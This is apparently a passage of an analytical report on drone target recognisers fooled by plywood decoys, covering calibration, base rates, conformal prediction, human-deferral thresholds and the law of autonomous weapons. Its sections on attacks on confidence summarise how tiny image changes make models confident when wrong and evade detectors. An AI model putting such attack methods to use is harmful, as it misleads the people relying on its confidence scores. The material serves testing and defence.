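In validation, the odds are 1 × 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. Plywood decoys lower the second factor from 18 to 0.90/0.70, or about 1.3, because they look much more like guns than tractors do. Setting out three decoys per gun lowers the first factor from 1 to one third. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

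| Share of flags that are real (all figures assumed) | One false object per gun | Three per gun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects, 5% flagged | 95% | 86% |
| Plywood howitzers, 70% flagged | 56% | 30% |

Decoys lower the share of detections that are real guns mainly because they resemble guns. Without decoys, it would take 42 ordinary objects per gun to bring that share down to 30%, although a farming district might well contain that many tractors and trailers. The validation figure of 95% depended on the developers' choice to test equal numbers of guns and ordinary objects, a ratio nobody should expect in the field.

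The enemy controls both factors. If the developers halve the share of plywood guns that the recogniser flags, from 70% to 35%, the enemy can cancel the improvement by setting out six decoys per real gun instead of three. At $600 per decoy, that costs the enemy another $1,800 per real gun.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, make the general point that calibration depends on both the classifier and the distribution of cases it meets. A buyer told that a recogniser is "well calibrated" should therefore ask which objects were in the test, and in what proportions.

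### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. He said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

The gap of 65 percentage points is as large as in the assumed case with three decoys per gun, but Simpson's account involves no decoys. The recogniser first received data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant, with only one surface-to-surface missile to find. It then received data from another sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data. Since the angle and the number of missiles both changed, the test cannot show which of them caused the failure.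 Simpson also did not say how many images the test used. Military Times later wrote that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", which goes further than the original report of a test.

An experiment with radar images suggests that the angle alone could do this much harm. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained recognisers on images of 40 types of civilian vehicle seen from some heights and tested them on images from other heights. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

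Shaya then trained the recogniser on images at the new angle for 30 of the types but not for the other ten. With a gap of 45 degrees, it identified only 9% of the images of those ten types correctly, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of those images as one of the 30 types. Shaya describes these as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only the recogniser's labels, not its confidence in them. Still, a recogniser that has not been trained on plywood howitzers may likewise label them as the most similar type in its training data.

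Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its viewing angle is far from any in the training data. This safeguard doesn't require a better model, because the system already has the viewing angle. It might have caught the Air Force's problem, but it would not catch a plywood gun seen from a familiar angle.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram compares a recogniser's confidence with its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. The points fall along the diagonal if the recogniser is well calibrated and below it if the recogniser is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

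| Confidence (all figures assumed) | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 (55%) | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 150 (75%) | 0.05 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 665 (95%) | 0 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.015, which looks excellent but can hide a complete failure on one decoy family. Suppose that 30 of the 700 answers in the top bin concerned plywood howitzers and that the recogniser labelled every one a howitzer. It was then right on 665 of the other 670, or just over 99%, so its slight underconfidence on ordinary objects offset its overconfidence on the decoys.

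*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 review of object detectors, warns that calibration often fails in new conditions and that the error can vary with the class and size of the object. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of software that screens text for malicious instructions, recommends reporting calibration on the attacks themselves, because the pooled figure doesn't show how confident a detector is about the attacks it misses.

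A tester could also give each decoy family its own figure, but a family contains no real guns, so every "howitzer" answer within it is wrong and even a sensible recogniser will look badly calibrated. The tester can avoid this, without extra flights, by mixing each family with real guns at a stated ratio. In the 100-site trial, the crew records 200 sightings of real howitzers and 200 of decoys from held-back families. To work out the result for three decoys per gun, the tester counts each decoy sighting three times. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because there are still only 20 held-back designs.

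Small bins are unreliable too. If a recogniser is right 80% of the time at a given confidence level, its measured accuracy in a bin of 50 independent answers could easily fall anywhere from 69% to 91%.

ECE also leaves out missed objects. A howitzer that the recogniser misses gets no confidence score, so a system that misses half the guns could still have a perfect ECE. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of infrared pictures from drones, repeats this criticism and describes another problem that matters at long range. Testers usually count a detection as right only if its box overlaps the true one enough, for instance by half of the area that the two boxes cover together. If a box 100 pixels wide and high is four pixels off to one side, the overlap is 92%. For a box ten pixels wide and high, the same shift reduces the overlap to 43%, and the detection counts as wrong. For distant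 targets, the calibration error may mostly reflect slightly misplaced boxes, so testers should report wrong names and wrong positions separately.

### Recalibrating for the field

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to correct a model's confidences. It divides the raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax turns them into confidences. With a temperature of 1, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for howitzer, truck and tractor give the howitzer a confidence of 0.84. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that to 0.63, but howitzer remains the top answer at any temperature. The developers choose the temperature that makes the confidences best fit a set of labelled images.

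Temperature scaling cannot tell a plywood decoy from a steel gun if both produce the same raw scores, because it lowers both confidences equally. With three types on the list, it also cannot lower the top answer's confidence below one third, so it could not reach the 30% that would be correct with three decoys per gun. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from reported confidence to observed accuracy, has no such limit. It could learn to turn 95% into 30%, which would be right on average until the enemy changed the number of decoys.

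These methods work well when labelled cases from the new conditions are available. Luo and colleagues designed their method to protect private data, so it needs only the average confidence and overall accuracy from the new data, and it adjusts the temperature until the two are equal. On the most severely degraded images in a standard test set, it reduced the median ECE to 0.029, almost five times better than without recalibration. But recalibration does not make a system better at recognising objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment where isotonic regression improved a detector's calibration in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

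Getting the labels is the difficult part for an army, because someone has to find out from wreckage or later pictures whether each flagged object was a gun. If 15 of 50 inspected objects turn out to be real, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, and the enemy may have added more decoys by the time the inspection ends. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a medical study, uses labelled outcomes from the new setting in a similar way and describes this as an audit after the fact, not a method for adapting in real time.

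The army could try to correct for the number of decoys without labels by using a standard method from medicine, which adjusts for diseases that are more common in one place than another. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) uses it for antibiotic resistance. The method takes the odds implied by the model's output, divides them by the ratio of cases to non-cases in the training data and multiplies the result by the local ratio. If the assumed army knew that there were three false objects for every gun, it would divide the validation odds of 18 to 1 by 3 and get 6 to 1, or 86%. That would be right for tractors. With plywood the true share is 30%, and the correction fails because it assumes that the false objects still look like those in the training data.

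The result is even worse if the army estimates the ratio from the recogniser's own output. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how to estimate a changed mix from unlabelled cases, again assuming that each class looks the same as before. A simple version uses only the share of objects that the recogniser flags. With one real gun for every three plywood ones, the recogniser flags 75% of all objects. In validation it flagged 90% of guns and 5% of other objects, so this method would estimate that 82% of the objects are guns, when the true figure is 25%. Using that estimate would raise the confidence in a flagged object from 95% to 99%.

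Using average confidence to estimate accuracy fails for a similar reason. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from the training data, which makes the estimate unreliable in the very conditions where an army would want it.

### Ensembles and unfamiliar objects

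An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained models. Disagreement between the models is a useful sign of doubt, but a good decoy may fool all of them. A majority vote can make matters worse, because voting helps only when each model is usually right. If each of five models flags 70% of plywood guns and their errors are independent, a majority will flag 84% of them. Requiring all five to agree would cut that to 17%, but the system would then flag only 59% of real guns. In practice, models trained on the same photographs probably make many of the same mistakes, so either voting rule would change these rates less.

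Another approach is to add a detector that measures how far an image is from the training data and rejects it if the distance is too great. This may well catch the striped Russian trucks, for the reason the Radionavigation Laboratory gave, but it is much less likely to catch a good plywood howitzer, because it resembles the training images. The detector may also reject real howitzers under nets and branches, so the tester should report how many real guns it removes.

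Results for these detectors also vary widely with the kind of unfamiliar object. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) compares many of them at a setting that accepts 95% of familiar images. One method, ViM, wrongly accepted only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, a nature collection, but 44% of those from Places, a collection of scenes. Its average over six collections was 27%, a poor guide to either result. Plain softmax confidence did worse, averaging 43%. None of the collections consists of copies built to resemble the familiar objects, so decoys could be even harder to detect.

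The deceiver may also learn how the detector works. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. A fair trial therefore lets the decoy builders see which decoys the detector rejected and try again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible types instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the list will include the right one. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the method. Suppose the army has 99 labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training. The tester looks up the recogniser's confidence in the correct type for each picture, sorts these 99 numbers, and takes the tenth lowest, say 0.15, as the cut-off. For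 every new picture, the system lists all the types with a confidence of at least 0.15.

Confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 produce a list with only "howitzer" on it, while 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 produce "howitzer or truck", so the user can see that the identification is uncertain. The list will include the correct type at least 90% of the time, however poor the recogniser is, but a poor recogniser will produce longer lists.

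The guarantee requires the new picture to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration pictures, meaning that shuffling all 100 would make no statistical difference, as if they had been drawn at random from the same pile. An enemy who sets out plywood guns after the calibration changes the mix of objects from which new pictures are drawn. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system lists only "howitzer" when it flags an object and only "other" when it does not. In validation, the list is right for 185 of 200 objects, or 92.5%. With 100 real guns and 300 plywood ones, it is right for 90 of each, or 45% overall.

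Adding "decoy" to the list of types and calibrating on inflatables would not restore the guarantee for plywood decoys, since they would still come from a different distribution than the calibration data. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each decoy family separately. Even when the cases are exchangeable, a family that makes up 5% of them could fool the system every time without violating a 90% guarantee.

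Researchers have developed versions that resist deliberate changes to an image, up to a chosen size. Many rely on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the picture. The noise limits how much a small change to the picture can affect the result, so the system can allow for the worst case by lowering its cut-off and listing more types. In the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, if the list includes the correct type at a rate β on unaltered pictures, the rate under attack is at least

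Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − *r*/σ),

where *r* is the size of the change, σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows what a guarantee of 90% under attack would require.

| Size of change relative to noise (*r*/σ) | Rate needed on unaltered pictures | Minimum number of calibration pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

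With fewer pictures than this, the system has to list every type, which guarantees that the list includes the right answer but makes it useless. Even with enough pictures, the lists get longer as they are required to include the right answer more often.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that the first robust method's guarantee, published in 2021, was invalid in practice because it ignored the error from estimating an average with a limited number of noisy copies of each image. After they corrected this, the method often listed every possible label. Two further changes made the lists up to 16.9 times shorter on ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 types of object. Earlier methods also ran the model about 100 times per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues' version needs only one run, which would matter on a small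 drone computer.

Robust conformal prediction still doesn't solve the problem of decoys, because it guarantees only that the list will include an image's original type after someone has altered the image. That helps when someone puts a patch on a real howitzer. But if a picture of a plywood howitzer is almost identical to a picture of a steel one, the robust method will tend to keep "howitzer" on the list, as its designers intended.

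### Attacks on confidence alone

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can corrupt a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. They made tiny changes to images that lowered confidence where the model was right and raised it where the model was wrong, and they discarded any change that altered the answer. In one example, the attack left the model more confident when it mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank than when it correctly identified a real tank.

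On ImageNet, one model's accuracy was 76% before and after the attack. But its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7% to 46%, even though the attackers had no access to the model's inner workings. The risk rose somewhat less for an ensemble of five models, from 6% to 38% when the attackers prepared the changes on similar models and to 29% when they used dissimilar ones. With full access to another model, the attackers could ensure that nearly all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong.

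The attack requires knowing which answers are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv count as a weakness. This would be less of a weakness in war, because an army knows which of its own guns are plywood decoys.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how attacks affect calibration. For a model that recognised German traffic signs with 97% accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.019 to 0.419 with no change in the model's answers. Attacks that only raised confidence did little harm to this model's calibration, because it was nearly always right. They would do far more harm to a recogniser that usually misidentified plywood decoys.

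Existing detectors also struggled with these attacks. In one test on a collection of everyday images, a detector classified 98% of cases correctly when the attack changed the model's answer, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when the attack just raised the model's confidence. One defence that Obadinma and colleagues propose raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that a good model is usually right. If a targeting system mistook a plywood howitzer for a real one, this defence could remove the low score that would be a person's only warning.

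Newer models have the same weakness. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about images. They tested seven ways of measuring confidence on each model with three sets of questions, for 84 combinations. In 83 of them, the attack made wrong answers tend to get higher confidence scores than right ones, although every answer stayed the same to the last character.

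They also tested a system that accepts answers above a confidence threshold, set to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Asking a separate model to check the answers helped only while the attackers could not access that model. An attacker who did not know which answers were right did less damage. The team tested this on two readings, and for both the attacker could still make confidence misleading in all 12 pairings of model and question set.

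These experiments changed pixels in finished images, and some also gave the attacker full access to the model. RAND describes that combination as the attacker's best case. RAND's printed patches failed once the drone flew high enough, and nobody in these studies painted a pattern on a vehicle to change only a recogniser's confidence. For now, extra plywood is the more practical threat to the assumed army. But full access is a realistic assumption, because drones crash in enemy territory and Ukrainian experts have already read the code from a Russian drone's unencrypted computer. To prepare for this, a tester can give the team that designs the decoys a copy of the recogniser, then compare the recogniser's accuracy and calibration before and after the team has worked with it.

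## Deciding when a person should decide

If a drone correctly estimates a 90% chance that an object is a howitzer, it could strike the object, fly on or send the picture to a person. The best choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out the basic rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that misreading a character carries a penalty of *e* and handing it to a clerk carries a penalty of *c*. The machine should give its own answer only if that answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c*/*e* of being correct. If the penalty is 20 for an error and 1 for asking, the threshold is 0.95. At that probability, the machine misreads five of every 100 characters on average, for a total penalty of 100, which equals the penalty for asking about all 100, and at any lower probability asking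 carries the smaller penalty.

### Three losses and two thresholds

A targeting system can make two kinds of mistake, and they are rarely equally bad. For the assumed army, let a false engagement cost 20, a missed howitzer 5, and a question to a person who is always right 1. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios matter. If *p* is the chance that the object is a real howitzer, the expected losses are:

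- strike: 20 × (1 − *p*)
- hold: 5 × *p*
- ask: 1

Striking has no higher an expected penalty than asking a person when *p* is 0.95 or higher, and holding has no higher an expected penalty than asking when *p* is 0.20 or lower. Between those values, the system should ask. If no one is available to ask, it should strike when *p* is 0.80 or higher, since striking and holding both have an expected penalty of 4 at 0.80.

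These thresholds are far more cautious than the 2.3% at which a shot paid for itself. That earlier calculation included only the price of the drone, while a loss of 20 also accounts for the chance that the false target is a tractor with a driver. Choosing the size of that loss is a commander's job, and developers who set a threshold without asking the commander for it are implicitly choosing it themselves.

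Assigning the same loss to every false engagement can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose hitting plywood has a loss of 5 and hitting an occupied tractor has a loss of 200. If an object is 90% likely to be a howitzer and otherwise plywood, the expected loss from striking is 0.5, so the drone should strike. If an object is 98% likely to be a howitzer and otherwise an occupied tractor, the expected loss is 4, so the drone should refer the decision to a person, even though the identification is more likely to be right. The recogniser therefore needs to report what else the object might be.

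### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now let the person approve 20% of decoys and reject 10% of real howitzers. Asking then costs

1 + 0.20 × 20 × (1 − *p*) + 0.10 × 5 × *p* = 5 − 3.5*p*.

With a fallible reviewer, the band in which the system should ask shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.91, because each question now carries a risk of its own. At *p* = 0.30, holding has an expected loss of 1.5. Asking has an expected loss of 3.95, and 2.8 of that comes from decoys that the reviewer would approve for a strike. The lower threshold rises so far because most objects with a low *p* are decoys, and the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of approving a strike on each decoy that the system alone would not have struck.

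The upper threshold moves less because few decoys are left for the reviewer to catch near 0.95, and the reviewer also rejects some real guns.

If the reviewer is bad enough, the band where asking is best disappears. Asking can help most at *p* = 0.80, where the system's own best choice has an expected loss of 4. Even there, asking lowers the expected loss only if the share of decoys approved and the share of real guns rejected add up to less than 75%. A reviewer who approves half the decoys and rejects a quarter of the guns therefore adds nothing under these losses. Both rates have to be measured on the doubtful pictures that the system would pass on, since a reviewer who does well on clear photographs may do much worse on those.

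### Why the confidence needs correcting first

These thresholds apply to the true chance that the object is real. The assumed recogniser assigns a probability of 0.95 to every object it flags, no matter how many plywood guns the enemy has set out, so a rule that strikes when the assigned probability is 0.95 will strike every flagged object. The table gives the expected loss per flagged object.

| What stands in the field (all figures assumed) | Flags that are real | Strike | Hold | Ask, reviewer always right | Ask, fallible reviewer |
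|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of guns and ordinary objects | 95% | 1.1 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| One plywood howitzer per gun | 56% | 8.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Three plywood howitzers per gun | 30% | 14.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

With three decoys per gun, the uncorrected rule gives a loss of 14 per object, more than nine times the loss from flying past. Raising the threshold does not help if flagged plywood decoys score as high as flagged steel guns.

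The army seldom knows the exact ratio of decoys to real guns, but a rough estimate from wreckage or an intelligence officer could be enough to choose between striking, asking the reviewer and holding fire. With the fallible reviewer, striking is best only if there is less than about one plywood howitzer for every eight real ones. Asking is best between that ratio and about nine decoys for every ten real guns, and above that the drone should hold fire.

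A drone that holds fire on every flag destroys nothing, so plywood decoys are enough to stop it. The 0.91 threshold requires odds of 10 to 1 that the target is a real gun. When decoys outnumber guns three to one, reaching those odds takes evidence that is 30 times as likely to come from a gun as from a decoy. A flag from the assumed recogniser is only 1.3 times as likely, and no choice of threshold would close that gap. The drone would have to collect more evidence, by flying closer or using another sensor, before either it or a person decided.

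### Warning signs besides low confidence

A good decoy gets a high confidence score, so some of the evidence has to come from outside that score. Disagreement between sensors is the easiest to use. If the daylight and thermal cameras from the recognition trial make independent mistakes and there is one unheated plywood gun for every real one, an object that both cameras flag has an 84% chance of being real. The chance falls to 24% if only the daylight camera flags it. With the fallible reviewer, the drone should ask when both cameras flag the object and hold when only the daylight camera does, so disagreement is not always a reason to ask. Heating the plywood weakens the test, because an object that both cameras flag then has only a 58% chance of being real.

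An unfamiliar appearance is a reason to ask at any confidence, high or low, though a good plywood copy may not look unfamiliar.

A single picture can't show a sudden rise in detections, so the system needs a separate counter. Suppose a flight over a sector normally produces four flags and today's produces twelve. If the flags were independent, chance alone would produce twelve or more on fewer than one in a thousand flights. And if the number of real guns has not changed, at most four of the twelve are real. But howitzers arrive in batteries, and a new battery could cause the same jump, so the rise is more useful as a reason to slow the system down than as a way to tell which objects are false.

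A target can also be too easy to find. Suppose that 10% of real howitzers and 60% of plywood ones stand uncovered in the open. With one decoy per gun, a flag on an uncovered howitzer then has an 18% chance of being right instead of 56%. An experienced artillery officer would probably notice this, and software could check for it, but the check may not work for long. The deceiver can cover the plywood with cheap nets, or leave a real gun in plain view in the hope that drones will classify it as a fake.

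Civilians near the target change the losses but not the probability that the object is a howitzer. If their presence adds 6 to the loss from any strike, then striking has a loss of 6 and holding fire a loss of 5, even when the object is certainly a howitzer. A person who reviews such a target has to decide whether destroying the gun justifies the expected harm, which a recognition score does not measure.

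Every extra sign sends more pictures to the reviewer, and a long queue raises the penalty for each question. If the reviewer is always right, doubling that penalty from 1 to 2 narrows the band to between 0.40 and 0.90, and raising it to 4 eliminates the band. A tester should therefore run all the signs together on the same flights and count the questions per hour, since five checks that each seem harmless may together overwhelm one person.

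### When nobody can answer

Jamming usually cuts the link near the target, which is also where the camera has its best view. If the drone falls back on the rule for two actions when the link fails, its strike threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80. An enemy could exploit this by placing a jammer beside a plywood howitzer, so that the drone strikes the decoy in cases where it would otherwise have asked a person.

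It is usually safer for an attack drone to keep the 0.95 threshold and hold fire below it. At *p* = 0.85, holding has an expected loss of 4.25 and striking 3, if the probability is right. But an enemy who is jamming the link may well have placed decoys too, which makes the probability less trustworthy. A howitzer that isn't struck will often still be there for the next drone, although holding is much more harmful if the battery is shelling friendly troops at that moment.

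The army also has to decide what "hold" means for an armed drone with ten minutes of battery left. The drone could return, disarm itself, or crash in an empty area. If it keeps searching until its battery runs out, it will come down, and a trial that ends when the drone goes into "hold" won't show where.

Another way to get around jamming is to have a person decide earlier. Lock-on drones already work like this, because the operator chooses the target while the link still works. But the operator sees the object from perhaps a kilometre away, where a plywood decoy is harder to tell from real equipment, and the drone gets a clearer view only after the operator has lost contact. A sensible design would let the onboard software cancel a strike based on what it sees up close, but not switch to a new target.

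In air defence, the default switches from holding fire to firing. If letting an armed drone through is 50 times as bad as wasting an interceptor on a decoy, firing is the better choice whenever the chance that the drone is armed exceeds about 2%. If asking a person is as bad as wasting an interceptor, it is never worthwhile, because the better of firing and holding always has a smaller expected loss. Mobile teams with six seconds to react could not wait for an answer in any case.

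The calculation changes if the object might be carrying people. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. If shooting down a passenger aircraft counts as a loss of 5,000 on the same scale, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the object is one adds 5 to the expected loss from firing, and a check becomes worthwhile again.

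| Situation | Default if no answer comes | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone searching by itself, link lost | Hold | The target is firing on friendly troops |
| Attack drone locked onto an operator's target, link lost | Continue | The lock has jumped, or the close view shows a false target or civilians |
| Air defence, small drone approaching a city | Fire | Interceptors are scarce and identification is reliable |
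| Air defence near civil or friendly air traffic | Hold until a second check | The object's speed and path rule out a crewed aircraft |

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Decoys are legal. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on how armies may fight and whom they must spare, lists them as permitted ruses, along with camouflage and misinformation. The same article forbids perfidy, which means killing, wounding or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection. Armies may therefore use plywood howitzers, but their gunners break the law if they fire from under a red cross to lure an enemy close. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

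The attacker's duties matter more for deferral. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be. Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Article 52 makes a similar presumption for objects that civilians normally use, such as houses and schools. In this report's terms, the legal default is to hold when there is doubt about whether a target is civilian.

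The Protocol doesn't specify a probability at which doubt begins, nor does it assign a loss to each kind of error. Chow's rule lets the drone strike at a probability of 0.96 even when a reviewer is available. A commander would find that hard to defend if a review would have taken ten seconds and the other 4% were tractors. If jamming has cut the link, the commander can argue that asking was no longer feasible. But anyone who expected the jamming could have chosen a different weapon, and Article 57 also covers that choice.

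Overconfidence causes a legal problem as well as a practical one. The presumptions protect civilians only when somebody doubts that a target is military. A recogniser that labels a farm trailer as a howitzer with 0.95 confidence gives the operator no sign of the doubt that should have stopped the attack.

Striking a plywood gun in an empty field breaks none of these rules, because it only wastes the attacker's weapon. But a plywood gun behind a block of flats draws fire towards the residents. Under Article 58, the defender must protect its own civilians from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible, so whoever places the decoys shares responsibility for where they stand.

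### National rules

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before they go into service.

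The directive's most useful provision for decoys applies when a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The system must then "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". These are the same two options as hold and ask, but they depend on the commander's limits rather than a recogniser's confidence score. The directive also requires weapons that use AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

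Another clause requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is expected to face differ substantially from those the officials approved. An army that retrained its recogniser against a new family of decoys might have to wait for approval while the old version kept attacking them.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review, including weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise these systems, and they may target only objects, not people. The exemption is consistent with the argument for firing by default in air defence. But it also removes a layer of review for saturation attacks, where decoys are most common, although the systems must still be tested.

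This wording dates from January 2023 and may be replaced. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to a dispute over whether the guardrails on AI in military operations are adequate. Small Wars Journal still treated the 2023 text as current in mid-August, but anyone designing a trial to meet the directive should check for a later version.

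Ukraine's rules are less clear. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported in June that they prohibit "fully autonomous targeting at the final stage". In August the same journal described a broader prohibition on using AI in the final stage of interception. The August wording is hard to reconcile with the drones that Ukraine's defence ministry recommended for procurement in September, which guide themselves to a moving vehicle without the pilot touching the controls. The narrower June wording, which would stop a machine from choosing the target, fits better. Neither report names the law or order.

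The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, collects several similar phrases used by other governments. British military policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states jointly asked in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Testers cannot measure any of these directly, but they can record whether the person received a usable picture, how many seconds they had to decide, and whether their refusal stopped the weapon.

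### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. It proposed that other autonomous weapons be used only against targets that are military by nature, such as howitzers, for a restricted time and area, where no civilians are present, and with a person able to step in. The assumed drone might meet these conditions if it searched a stretch of front empty of civilians. But decoys make it much harder for an army to estimate how many of its strikes will hit something other than a howitzer, and an army that cannot estimate this will struggle to argue that the weapon's effects are predictable.

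At the end of 2026 there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons of the kind the Red Cross wanted. In November the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots gives a similar count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

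*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same outcome.

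In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledges that the UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding deal that year. Campaigners in the same article complain of two more years of delay. The mandate leaves open whether the eventual text will be binding, and it gives armies no common standard on doubt or decoys before 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of the weapons under discussion.

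### The case for more autonomy

CSIS makes the fullest practical case for autonomy. Nearly every drone depends on a link to its operator, and most become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link. A strike by a single small drone already takes several people, which limits how many drones an army can use. Autonomy would also move soldiers out of danger. CSIS gives the example of an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026, after which it took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members. It also argues that waiting puts the United States at a disadvantage, because Russia learns from every autonomous attack in the meantime.

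The argument from jamming is strong, but much of it supports autonomy in flying and in the final approach, after a person has picked the target. Lock-on already provides that. The argument supports letting the machine choose the target only when nobody could have picked it beforehand, as with mobile guns deep behind the front. CSIS also wants each expansion of autonomy to come with performance evaluation and risk assessment, and a decoy trial could be part of that.

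The need for speed is a better argument for removing human approval in air defence, where a person may be too slow. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian developer who says his drones killed Russian soldiers without human control, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules. He has a commercial interest in that change, but a person who must approve dozens of interceptions within seconds may add little more than delay.

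Supporters of autonomy could also appeal to Chow's rule. If software does reject decoys that fool people, as officials and manufacturers told CSIS, asking a person may sometimes make the result worse. The calculation with the fallible reviewer allows for this, but whether it happens has to be measured.

The Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, up from $225 million when the group began in late 2025. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Some suppliers have resisted the push for autonomy. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control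 Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

### The case for a ban

Some arguments for a ban do not depend on how well the weapons work. Supporters hold that nobody should leave a decision to kill to software, and that when such a weapon kills the wrong people, the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the state can each blame another. Small Wars Journal adds that a drone without a link may leave no operator log or video, so investigators would struggle to tell whether an attack was lawful. The army that sent the drone also loses information. If the only images are destroyed in the attack, nobody on its side learns that the target was a plywood decoy, and the next drone attacks it too.

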